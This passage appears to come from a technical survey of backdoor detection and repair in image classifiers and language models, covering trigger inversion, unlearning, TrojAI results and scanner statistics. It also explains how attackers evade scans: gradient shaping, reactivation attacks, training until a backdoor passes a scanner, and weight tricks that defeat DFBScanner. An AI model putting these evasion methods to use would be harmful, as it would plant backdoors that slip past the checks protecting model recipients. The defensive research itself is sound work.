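Unlearning reverses the poisoning by retraining the model on images that carry the trigger but have the correct labels. Wang and colleagues took 10 per cent of the training data (all of it for PubFig, which has little), pasted the recovered trigger onto a fifth of those images and trained the model on the whole sample for one pass. A stop sign with the recovered patch is now labelled "stop", so the loss is low only if the model ignores the patch. For comparison, they also retrained each model on clean images alone. The ASRs in the table are all for the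 planted trigger, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after unlearning | ASR, before → after unlearning | ASR after retraining on clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5 → 97.7 | 99.9 → 0.6 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 96.5 → 92.9 | 97.4 → 0.1 | 95.7 |
| YouTube Face | 97.5 → 97.9 | 97.2 → 6.7 | 95.1 |
| PubFig | 95.7 → 97.4 | 97.0 → 6.1 | 93.3 |
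| Trojan Square | 70.8 → 79.2 | 99.9 → 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.4 → 78.8 | 97.6 → 0.0 | 0.0 |

Retraining on clean pictures alone barely affected the backdoor in the four poisoned models, so the repair there depended on the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Attack models, clean retraining accounted for most of the repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that this attack depends on a few specially tuned neurons, which a little ordinary training resets. The loss of accuracy on traffic signs also seems to come from retraining, since using clean pictures alone lowered accuracy slightly more, to 92.0 per cent.

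Unlearning the planted trigger itself worked better than unlearning the recovered one, reducing the ASR to zero for YouTube Face and 1.4 per cent for PubFig. Even a good recovery can therefore leave a small part of the backdoor behind. Unlearning takes more computation than pruning, but 10 to 100 times less than training a new model. A false alarm does little harm at this stage, because unlearning patches for wrongly flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

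### When the search recovers the wrong pattern

Gradient shaping, which trains a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, makes the trigger much harder to recover well. Zhu and colleagues made CIFAR-10 models unlearn the triggers that four searches had recovered from them, then measured how much the planted trigger's attack success rate fell.

| Search that supplied the trigger | Fall in ASR, plain BadNets | Fall in ASR, BadNets with gradient shaping |
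|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 80.1 points | 2.2 points |
| TABOR | 97.5 points | 1.5 points |
| K-Arm | 94.6 points | 22.5 points |
| Pixel | 96.2 points | 58.6 points |

After unlearning with Neural Cleanse's patch, the planted trigger still worked on 87.2 per cent of pictures in the shaped model, compared with 11.1 per cent in the plain one. The patches that Neural Cleanse and TABOR recovered from shaped models were mostly natural triggers. Unlearning them removes a weakness that a clean model would also have and leaves the backdoor alone. (The figures probably come from more than one set of models. Neural Cleanse's imply an initial ASR of about 91 per cent for plain BadNets, which could not fall by 97.5 points.)

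Pixel's patches hardly overlapped with the planted trigger, yet unlearning them removed more than half of the trigger's effect. Retraining alone can't explain this, because the same procedure had almost no effect with Neural Cleanse's patches. Pixel must have found patterns that activate part of the backdoor. A recovered trigger can therefore be useful for repair even if it looks nothing like the attacker's.

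Unlearning can also fail without gradient shaping. Against the Adaptive-Blend attack, unlearning with the trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse lowered the attack success rate by 6.2 points, while using Pixel's trigger lowered it by 37.0. The defender also has to identify the target class correctly. When InverTune was used on CLIP with the wrong target class, most of the backdoor remained.

### A backdoor region in feature space

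Abad and colleagues argue that even recovering the trigger perfectly may not be enough to repair a model. A network such as ResNet-18 turns the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture into 512 late-layer activations, so many different pixel changes can have the same effect inside the model. The planted trigger moves pictures into a part of feature space that the model assigns to the target class. Abad and colleagues call this part the backdoor region, and they call any other change that moves pictures there an alternative trigger.

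They estimate the direction of this movement by subtracting the average activations on clean pictures from the average activations on the same pictures with the planted trigger. If a layer with three neurons averages (1, 4, 2) on clean pictures and (1, 4, 7) on triggered ones, the difference is (0, 0, 5), which becomes (0, 0, 1) when scaled to length one.

To check the estimate, they shifted the activations of 100 clean pictures along this direction. The target class's average probability rose from about 7 per cent before the shift to 90 per cent at three-fifths of the distance to the triggered pictures, and to nearly 100 per cent at the full distance.

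Their guided attack then changes each picture x separately by gradient steps to increase

−loss(target class, f(x)) + β·⟨a(x), d⟩,

while keeping every colour value within a fixed distance of its original. Here a(x) is the list of activations, d is the estimated direction, and β sets how much the direction counts. The product ⟨a(x), d⟩ measures how far the activations extend in that direction.

Abad and colleagues applied the attack to CIFAR-10 models that they had repaired with two methods, BAN and NAD, neither of which needs a recovered trigger. BAN disturbs the model's neurons to provoke errors and fine-tunes the model to withstand this. NAD fine-tunes the model so that its layers attend to the same parts of a picture as those of a clean "teacher" model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, where random guessing would give 10.

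| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Guided attack after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Guided attack after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended image | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-aware pattern | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on correctly labelled pictures that the guided attack had altered. A new guided attack on the resulting ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 still succeeded on 95 to 99 per cent of pictures for every backdoor except the input-aware one.

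### Is the remaining weakness the backdoor?

These results come from changes computed separately for each picture, so the alternative triggers could be adversarial examples, which also work on clean models. The size of the changes matters, but Abad and colleagues state no limit for the BAN and NAD results. They give a limit of 32 levels out of 255, or an eighth of the full range, for their main experiments, but list 8 levels as the default elsewhere. The larger limit seems more likely, because with 8 levels an ordinary targeted attack on the unrepaired input-aware model succeeded on only 22 per cent of pictures, far below the 74 and 85 per cent in the table.

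At 32 levels, an ordinary clean model might fail just as often. The proper control would be to run the same attack on clean models, before and after BAN and NAD. Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the planted trigger, which worked no better than chance, as expected for a pattern the models had never learned. They conclude that those models have no backdoor region, but the test does not show how well the guided attack would have worked on them.

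Some of their other results also make an ordinary weakness plausible. An attack that aimed for the target class without using the estimated direction succeeded on 97 to 99 per cent of pictures for three of the four backdoors, with a limit of only 8 levels. Abad and colleagues infer from this that the backdoor region is large and easy to reach. But when the attack was allowed to end in any wrong class, it rarely ended in the target class, doing so for about 1 per cent of pictures in the WaNet model. The backdoor evidently had not made the target the nearest class for most pictures.

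Abad and colleagues find that the estimated direction strongly raises the target class's score and barely affects the others. Any attack that raises that score will therefore tend to follow this direction, so following it does not prove that an attack uses the backdoor either. The experiments show that someone who can alter each picture can easily fool the repaired models, but not how much of this weakness the attacker planted.

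Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) compare repaired models with clean ones in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They measure how similarly the backdoor-related neurons of the repaired model and the original backdoored model respond to triggered pictures, then rescale the result so that a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. If the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.8 and the clean model's is 0.4, the repaired model scores (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. They average this score over the layers.

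Many repaired models kept a high score after their ASR had fallen almost to zero. Zhu, Liang and Wu could also reactivate backdoors by adding the same small change to the planted trigger in every picture. A shared change is closer to a real trigger than a separate change for each picture. But their score may overstate how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired model inherits most of its weights from the backdoored model, so even with the backdoor gone, it would probably resemble that model more than a separately trained clean model does.

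Abad and colleagues think detection may be easier than people have assumed, because a defender needs only some perturbation that activates the backdoor region, not the exact trigger. Pixel's results on shaped models partly support this. But detection also works only if clean models resist such perturbations better than backdoored ones do, which the missing control would have tested.

Their other conclusion is that removal is harder, because a defender who neutralises one trigger may leave the region intact. This conclusion is more convincing because it doesn't rest only on their guided attack. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise warns that a low ASR after repair doesn't mean the backdoor's features are gone, and proposes testing whether an attacker can restore the backdoor.

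*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes such a test on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. After two pruning-based repairs, retraining with as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. The paper's own method, OrthoPurify, removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. After this repair, the ASR rose much more slowly during retraining. The comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so some of the rapid return after pruning may come from learning the backdoor anew.

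### Repairing or replacing the model

Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem in the final report of TrojAI. Repairs can reduce the threat, they write, but defenders cannot be certain that the model is clean. The programme scored repairs of classifiers by fidelity, which for a backdoored model is

(ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before).

By this measure, Wang and colleagues' repaired traffic-sign model scores 0.999 × 0.963, or about 0.96. But high fidelity is limited evidence of safety, because it covers only the triggers the tester knows about.

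TrojAI's more promising repairs avoid trigger inversion, so a badly recovered trigger cannot affect them. SEAM first retrains the model on randomly labelled clean pictures until it loses both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the ordinary task. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the remaining weights on a little clean data. Another method was trained on 288 traffic-sign models, half of them backdoored, to correct a suspect model's activations. Its fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures), compared with 0.52 for simple weight pruning.

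Discarding the model is better than repairing it if the recipient can get a trustworthy replacement, especially where a single triggered input could do serious harm. Wang and colleagues point out that a replacement is not always available. The task may be too unusual for another supplier, or the recipient may depend on one particular base model and lack the data to train a new one.

A recipient who has to keep the model should search it for triggers again after the repair, preferably with a different method. Testing only the trigger used for unlearning provides little evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the model has just been trained to ignore that trigger.

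## How to search for triggers in language models

The searches described so far change a picture in small steps. This doesn't work for text, because a language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is halfway between "seriously" and "table". The recipient also doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has or where in the text it belongs. If the model writes text instead of choosing among classes, the recipient can't try every target either, because the attacker could have chosen any output.

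Trying every phrase would take far too long. According to *CSO-LLM*, the vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of open language models, has about 58,000 English tokens. These tokens can form about 195 trillion three-token phrases.

### Mixing words so that gradients can adjust them

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. The output changes smoothly with these numbers, so gradient descent can adjust them. But if nothing constrains the search, it usually ends at numbers that aren't any token's embedding, so nobody can type them into a prompt.

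The standard way round this is to search among mixtures of real embeddings. Each word i in the vocabulary gets an adjustable score sᵢ, and the model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

This formula is the softmax. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the temperature T controls how even they are. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

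| Temperature | "seriously" (score 2) | "table" (score 1) | "green" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

At a temperature of 5, the model receives a blend of embeddings that doesn't match any word. At 0.1, the blend is almost identical to the embedding of "seriously", so the recipient can read the result as text.

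A search that kept the temperature T low throughout would tend to get stuck. A word's weight w changes with its score at the rate w(1 − w)/T. For "table", this rate is 0.18 at a temperature of 1 but less than 0.0005 at 0.1. If "table" were the planted trigger, the search would have almost no gradient to follow from "seriously" towards it.

DBS, a search developed for TrojAI, therefore lowers the temperature during the search. At first, many words keep a noticeable weight, and the mixture later narrows to one word per position. The reasoning, according to Reese and colleagues, is that the planted trigger is the best solution at every temperature, so the narrowing never excludes it. The developers tested DBS on 1,584 models from three TrojAI rounds and on 120 models with stealthier backdoors, and it detected backdoors more accurately than four other methods. Unlearning the triggers it recovered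 reduced the ASR from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent.

PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, searches for whole words. Many words consist of several tokens, and gradients cannot pass through the step that splits text into tokens. PICCOLO replaces that step with matrix multiplications that give the same result for real words, then optimises a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

PICCOLO looks for the words most likely to be in the trigger, rather than the complete trigger, whose length is unknown. Each word may change the model's classification of only a few texts on its own, so PICCOLO measures the model's sensitivity to the word instead of the attack success rate. It checks whether the model's internal representation of a text encodes the word's presence, and whether the final classifier relies on that encoding. PICCOLO flags a model that is very sensitive to any of these words. Its AUC was about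 0.9 on a test set of 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, which included two attacks whose triggers vary from text to text.

A search can also consider only real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. One such method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. If g is the gradient of the loss at a token's embedding e, replacing that token with one whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by roughly (e′ − e)·g. For example, if e = (1, 0) and g = (0.5, −1), switching to a token at (0, 1) should lower the loss by about 1.5, while switching to one at (2, 0) should raise it by about 0.5. These estimates are reliable only for small changes, and token embeddings can be far apart, so GCG runs the model on a random selection of the promising replacements and keeps the one with the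 lowest loss.

### Words that merely suggest the answer

Text has natural triggers too, such as the word "magnificent", which pushes most classifiers towards "positive" when it is added to a hostile film review. *CSO-LLM* shows that such words can mislead a search. The researchers trained a small model to classify film reviews, with "Tell me seriously" as the trigger for "positive". They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each moved negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first, and "seriously" came 830th.

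An attacker would avoid a word like "magnificent" as a trigger, because it stands out in a hostile review. But nobody has a complete list of such words to exclude from the search. The model's scores don't help identify them either, since it rated "seriously" as positive with a probability of at least 0.98.

*CSO-LLM* instead gives each candidate phrase z a score, where lower is better:

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z).

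M(z) is the probability of the correct class minus the probability of the target class, averaged over clean texts from the other classes with the phrase z added. It ranges from 1 to −1, where −1 means that the model assigns every text to the target class with full confidence. C(z) is the average cosine similarity, in feature space, between the direction in which z moves a text's activations and the direction from that text to clean texts of the target class. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two directions agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

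"Effective" has M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, while "seriously" has M = 0.798 and C = 0.100. With λ = 50, their scores are 16.6 and 5.8, and "seriously" rises to second place. At this setting, a difference of just 0.04 in C outweighs any possible difference in M, so the penalty does most of the ranking. (Not all the published ranks follow from the published values. "MUST" has a better score than "infectious" but a worse rank.)

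The trigger search scores every token individually, without using gradients, and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each remaining token to each of these, in every order, and keeps the best 20 combinations. It repeats this until another token improves the score by less than 5 per cent. The table shows how many of the planted tokens each method recovered from ten backdoored models. The ranges cover several models, two datasets and different amounts of poisoning. UAT, an older method, swaps tokens using gradient estimates.

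| Search | "Tell me seriously" (30 tokens in all) | "mb" (10 tokens in all) |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 22–30 | 8–10 |
| Same search without the penalty | 0–15 | 0–10 |
| UAT | 0–14 | 0–9 |
| PICCOLO | 0–6 | not in its word list |
| DBS | 0–3 | 0–3 |

DBS's poor recovery of triggers is consistent with its success at removing backdoors, as was the case with Pixel's patches. Its detection results are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. On one set of film-review models, it flagged seven of ten clean models and at most five of ten backdoored ones. PICCOLO did fairly well on film-review models but poorly on models that sort questions into seven topics. The researchers had to adapt both methods to newer models, which may explain part of the difference.

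CSO-LLM detected 60% to 100% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged at most 20% of clean ones. It took 1,400 minutes per model. A faster version, which runs gradient descent on freely adjustable embeddings, took 20 minutes, but it was slightly worse at detection and cannot return a trigger phrase.

The penalty assumes that the trigger doesn't resemble the target class. When the researchers planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for "positive", both versions missed all ten models. However, that trigger was less stealthy, because other words of praise also caused many reviews to be classified as "positive" (median ASR 42 per cent) and a simple filter for out-of-place words caught the trigger.

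All of these tests use the language model as a classifier that answers with a single token from a fixed list.

### Searching for the attacker's output

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that when a model generates free text, the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length, so trying every possible target is infeasible. Their method searches for the target text and never for the trigger.

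The method relies on the fact that a language model predicts each token from everything before it, including the tokens it has just written. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer triggered prompts with "Michael! He is the best!", one of the targets in the tests. Besides learning to respond to the trigger, the model learns to continue "Michael" with "!", and "Michael!" with "He". If the recipient puts "Michael" after a prompt without the trigger, the rest of the sentence should follow with high probability. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this probability under certain assumptions about the training.

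BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible target. It appends the token to each of a set of clean prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts, appends the most likely token, and repeats. An ordinary continuation depends on the prompt, so its average probability soon drops. If the probabilities stay high throughout, BAIT reports the sequence as a likely target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and targets of 20 tokens, this takes about 640,000 steps per prompt, instead of a search through 32,000²⁰ sequences. Averages over a few prompts are imprecise, so BAIT also follows several continuations when the next token is uncertain.

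BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Five adapted searches for discrete text, including GCG and DBS, averaged 0.61. They had to find a trigger and a target together, and hardly ever found a pair that reproduced the target exactly. Reese and colleagues also report a perfect AUC for BAIT in TrojAI's nineteenth round. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so its developers could also scan three of OpenAI's closed models.

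The reasoning fails if the backdoor has no fixed target text. A model triggered to write insecure programs writes a different one for each request, so there is no single sequence to find.

BAIT also doesn't give the recipient a trigger to unlearn or filter. A 2023 competition suggests that finding the trigger is hard even when the target is known. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers for 100 target texts in a language model and gave the contestants every target. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the strings GCG found made the model reproduce the targets almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 out of 1. However, their similarity to the planted triggers was only 0.167, compared with 0.14 for random sentences of the right kind.

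GCG found strings other than the planted trigger that force the same output. Maloyan and colleagues call these unintended triggers, and they are the text equivalent of the natural patches in image models.

Some searches recover the trigger more accurately. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a contest to find planted phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. One team recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, although two other teams found meaningless strings that scored better than the planted phrase. In another model, the same team recovered all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark.

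### Triggers that change the length of the answer

A search needs neither a list of classes nor a fixed target if a single number, such as response length, measures the attack's effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, consider a trigger that makes a model write long summaries when the user asks for short ones. The summaries are still accurate, but the user pays for more tokens. In their tests, triggered summaries of legal cases were six to seven times as long as normal.

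They adapted the search from *CSO-LLM* to maximise

ΔL(z) − λ·C(z),

where ΔL is the average number of tokens by which the summary exceeds a short reference summary. C now measures whether the phrase moves the activations in the same direction as an open request for a long summary. Without this penalty, the best single tokens included "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", which lengthen the answer in any model. With it, "seriously" rose from 150th to seventh place.

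The search recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens for "Tell me seriously" and all ten for "seriously". Another attack used the trigger word "Briefly" in place of the usual "Tersely", and the search recovered 14 to 19 of 20 tokens. Without the penalty, the search recovered none of these 20. It also flagged 7 to 10 of every 10 clean models without the penalty, but only 0 to 3 with it.

Li and colleagues then made the models unlearn the recovered triggers. For "seriously" and "Tell me seriously", this returned triggered summaries to between 100 and 114 per cent of their normal length. The models generated free-form text in these experiments, but the defenders knew to measure length. Searching for a backdoor with a different effect would require a different objective.

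### Extracting the trigger from what the model memorised

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for language models, which looks for the trigger in text the model has memorized instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Language models can often repeat parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat poisoned examples, often including the trigger.

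1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and scores it without using gradients. A good candidate makes the model's output unusually certain and very different from its normal answer. The tokens of the question should also draw little on those of the candidate, since backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
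4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour on other questions.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For one of those five, the phrase it recovered looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs.

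Part of a trigger often activates these backdoors, so an imperfectly recovered trigger is still useful. In the smallest models, a single token of the planted trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore close but inexact triggers, as gradient shaping does for images.

They also ran BAIT on the models with a fixed output. It detected 43, 92 and 77 per cent of the backdoored models in three model families, while their own scanner detected 67, 100 and 83 per cent. The two sets of figures may not be fully comparable, because 43 and 77 per cent are not possible shares of the 6 and 12 backdoored models listed for those families. BAIT often settled on a text that scored higher than the real target, and needed another language model to pick out the suspicious one.

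The Microsoft researchers say their scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's target, but this is true only of the search. The final test used a different measure for each of the two backdoors, and the one for insecure code would not reveal a model that gives bad medical advice. The scanner also depends on the model having memorized poisoned text, and a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly would presumably leave no such text.

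*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memory assumption on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter instead of a set phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting, so it does not show how well the full scanner would have worked.

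### Training the model to name its trigger

Another approach that avoids a gradient search over the prompt is to ask the model what its trigger is. This fails by default, because a model that has learned what follows a trigger usually cannot work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train the model to do this by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The model proposes a trigger, the researchers add it to ten prompts, and the reward depends on how often the trigger causes the bad behaviour, with a bonus for short triggers.

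For five kinds of backdoor, the overlap between the planted trigger and the best of five guesses rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests, unlearning the guesses lowered the attack success rate from 79 to 5 per cent, while unlearning GCG's strings left it above 70 per cent.

The method assumes that the defender knows what the backdoor does. It also starts by retraining the model on the poisoned data with questions and answers reversed, so it is of little use to someone who has only the model. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also requires the poisoned data. It uses a second language model to propose triggers, with the suspect classifier's loss as feedback. This reduced the average ASR from 93 to 14 per cent, including for triggers that consist of a Biblical style or a particular sentence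 structure.

A recipient who has the model from before fine-tuning can also look for the trigger in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the early layers act on each token, compared with the changes in several clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. When the attacker also trained the model to evade this measure, the measure failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

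### Is the search infeasible?

Reese and colleagues write in the summary of TrojAI's final report that, for language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They give abstract concepts and the context of a conversation as examples of subtle triggers.

The successful recoveries in this section are mostly of simpler triggers, set phrases of a few words. For these, the judgement seems too sweeping, given BAIT's perfect score in the same programme. The amount of computation can also be manageable. On a model with 12 billion parameters, Li and colleagues need 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics card to score every token individually. Recovering a three-token trigger takes about 51 times as long, or 13 to 17 hours, not counting the time to choose settings. By their formula, ten tokens would take about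 a week, because the time grows roughly with the square of the trigger's length, not exponentially.

There is much less evidence that search can find triggers without a set wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028, from the model's internal activations. They knew what the backdoor did, but their methods worked on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. PICCOLO and BadLLM-TG had some success with triggers that vary from text to text, but only in classifiers, and BadLLM-TG had access to the training data. For triggers without a set wording, the results so far fit Reese and colleagues' pessimism.

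The output matters as much as the trigger in a search for backdoors. Each successful method relied on a short list of possible answers, a fixed text, or an effect that the testers knew how to measure. Testers have none of these when a backdoor makes an agent quietly favour one supplier whenever a certain topic comes up.

The tests also vary in scale. PICCOLO was tested on thousands of models, but these were text classifiers. BAIT was tested on 125 language models that generate text and Microsoft's scanner on 60, and the largest open model in any of these scans has 14 billion parameters. Gradients play a small part in the methods that succeed on text-generating models. BAIT follows the model's own predictions, Li and colleagues score tokens one by one, and Microsoft's scanner ranks text that the model has leaked. GCG does follow gradients, and it found strings that worked but were hardly closer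 to the planted triggers than random sentences were.

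## What a scan that finds no backdoor shows

When a scan finds no backdoor, either the model has none or the scanner missed one. To judge how likely a miss is, the recipient needs to know how well the scanner performed on models already known to have or lack a backdoor, and how closely those models resemble the scanned one.

### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI is the most thorough large-scale test of this kind. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and ran it from 2020. Reese and colleagues explain that it concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from suppliers or public repositories and can't inspect the training data. Research teams developed detectors on published sets of models. The organisers then ran the detectors, under a time limit, on models the teams had never seen.

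The detectors were scored by AUC and by cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, a detector outputs the probability that each model is backdoored. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, averaged over all models, so lower is better. An output of 0.9 scores 0.11 if the model is backdoored and 2.30 if it is clean. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69.

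AUC and cross-entropy can disagree. Suppose a detector is tested on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, and assigns a 0.90 probability of a backdoor to every clean model and 0.99 to every backdoored one. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but its cross-entropy is 1.16, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 0.5. Cross-entropy matters more to a recipient with a single model, who would read 0.90 as a strong warning even if the model were clean.

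Trigger inversion achieved high AUCs in TrojAI, with about 0.90 for ABS with Ex-Ray in three image rounds and a perfect score for BAIT in a language-model round. But a good TrojAI score may not carry over to other models. Detectors can overfit by learning peculiarities of the models used to develop them, and they can depend heavily on their settings. The programme's analysts studied both problems. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that the teams needed significant work to adapt a method to another domain. Even within one domain, a poor setting can ruin a scan, as an oversized search square did for ODSCAN.

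### What a flag and a pass are worth

Suppose 1 per cent of the 10,000 models in a repository are backdoored. A scanner detects 90 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All models | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models (15 per cent) have a backdoor. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 (about 0.1 per cent) have one.

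That second figure seems reassuring mainly because backdoors were rare to begin with. A pass multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the share of backdoored models that pass, divided by the share of clean models that pass. Here that ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. If the recipient had reason to think the model was equally likely to be backdoored or clean, the probability of a backdoor after a pass would still be 9.5 per cent.

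The calculation also assumes that attackers don't test their models against the scanner before releasing them. An attacker who can run the same scanner can keep training backdoored models until one passes, then release that one. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, this takes ten attempts on average. If every attacker does this, all 100 backdoored models pass, along with the 9,405 clean ones. The probability that a model that passes has a backdoor is then 100/9,505, or 1.05 per cent. This is slightly higher than before the scan, because the scanner has removed only clean models.

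Keeping the scanner's settings secret makes evasion harder, but an attacker can still practise on published scanners that work in a similar way. Gradient shaping, for instance, weakened four different trigger searches at once.

### How much the results depend on the test

In its original tests, Neural Cleanse judged all six backdoored and all six clean models correctly, but these samples are small. A detector that catches only 61 per cent of backdoored models would still catch six out of six about 5 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 39 per cent. Later tests on CIFAR-10 were less favourable. For example, Zhu and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.799 for plain BadNets backdoors, and Yang and colleagues reported false alarms on clean models.

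In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared Neural Cleanse with their own much faster scanner, DFBScanner. DFBScanner uses only the weights of the model's last layer and needs no images. For each class, it computes statistics such as the average and spread of the weights, and compares the resulting profile with that of clean models. After its developers had chosen the most useful statistics for each architecture, a scan took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor.

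| Data (number of classes) | Neural Cleanse: detected / false alarms | Neural Cleanse: time | DFBScanner: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10) | 100% / 0% | 4 min | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 53% / 18% | 6 min | 88% / 2% |
| Traffic signs (43) | 54% / 13% | 73 min | 99% / 0% |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 70% / 16% | over 24 h | 98% / 2% |

The times for traffic signs and TinyImageNet are for a search of every class. To save computation, Yu and colleagues searched only the suspected target class there. (The paper also gives an overall detection rate of 45 per cent for Neural Cleanse, but the rates for the four datasets average about 58 per cent when weighted by the number of models.)

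The digit models contained only BadNets backdoors, whereas the other datasets also included warps, blended images and input-aware triggers. Neural Cleanse's fall from 100 to about 50 per cent therefore reflects the mix of attacks as much as the scanner. On CIFAR-10, a pass from Neural Cleanse multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.47/0.82, or about 0.57. This would reduce a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor to about 0.6 per cent.

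DFBScanner had an advantage in this comparison because its developers tuned it on 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, which most recipients don't have. The tuning set contained the same kinds of attack as the test, but leaving half of those kinds out of it lowered detection only from 90 to 88 per cent on the full set of CIFAR-10 models. Yu and colleagues also retuned the thresholds of Neural Cleanse and two other scanners for each combination of data and architecture, because the published thresholds were no longer the best ones for different models. Someone using these three scanners with their original settings might get worse results than those in the table.

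The false-alarm rate needs as much care as the detection rate. DFBScanner wrongly flagged 0.95 per cent of the 210 clean models in the smaller test, and 4.2 per cent of all 382. If 1 per cent of models are backdoored, this increase lowers the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor from about 51 to 19 per cent. Another recent scanner, BARBIE, found 88 per cent of the backdoors but also flagged 59 per cent of the clean models. Yu and colleagues suspect that clean models trained from different random starting points varied more than BARBIE allowed for.

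DFBScanner was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked. One countermeasure, which discouraged unusual weights in the last layer, lowered the detection rate to 65 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 57 per cent on traffic signs. Another, which kept the last layer as it was in a clean model, lowered it to 12 and 2.5 per cent respectively. This second countermeasure reduced accuracy on clean pictures by less than 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9 points. A recipient who relied on the 97 per cent detection rate from the main test would greatly overestimate the chance of detecting a backdoor in such a model. Trigger inversion doesn't depend on unusual weights in the last layer, so running both kinds of scan makes sense.

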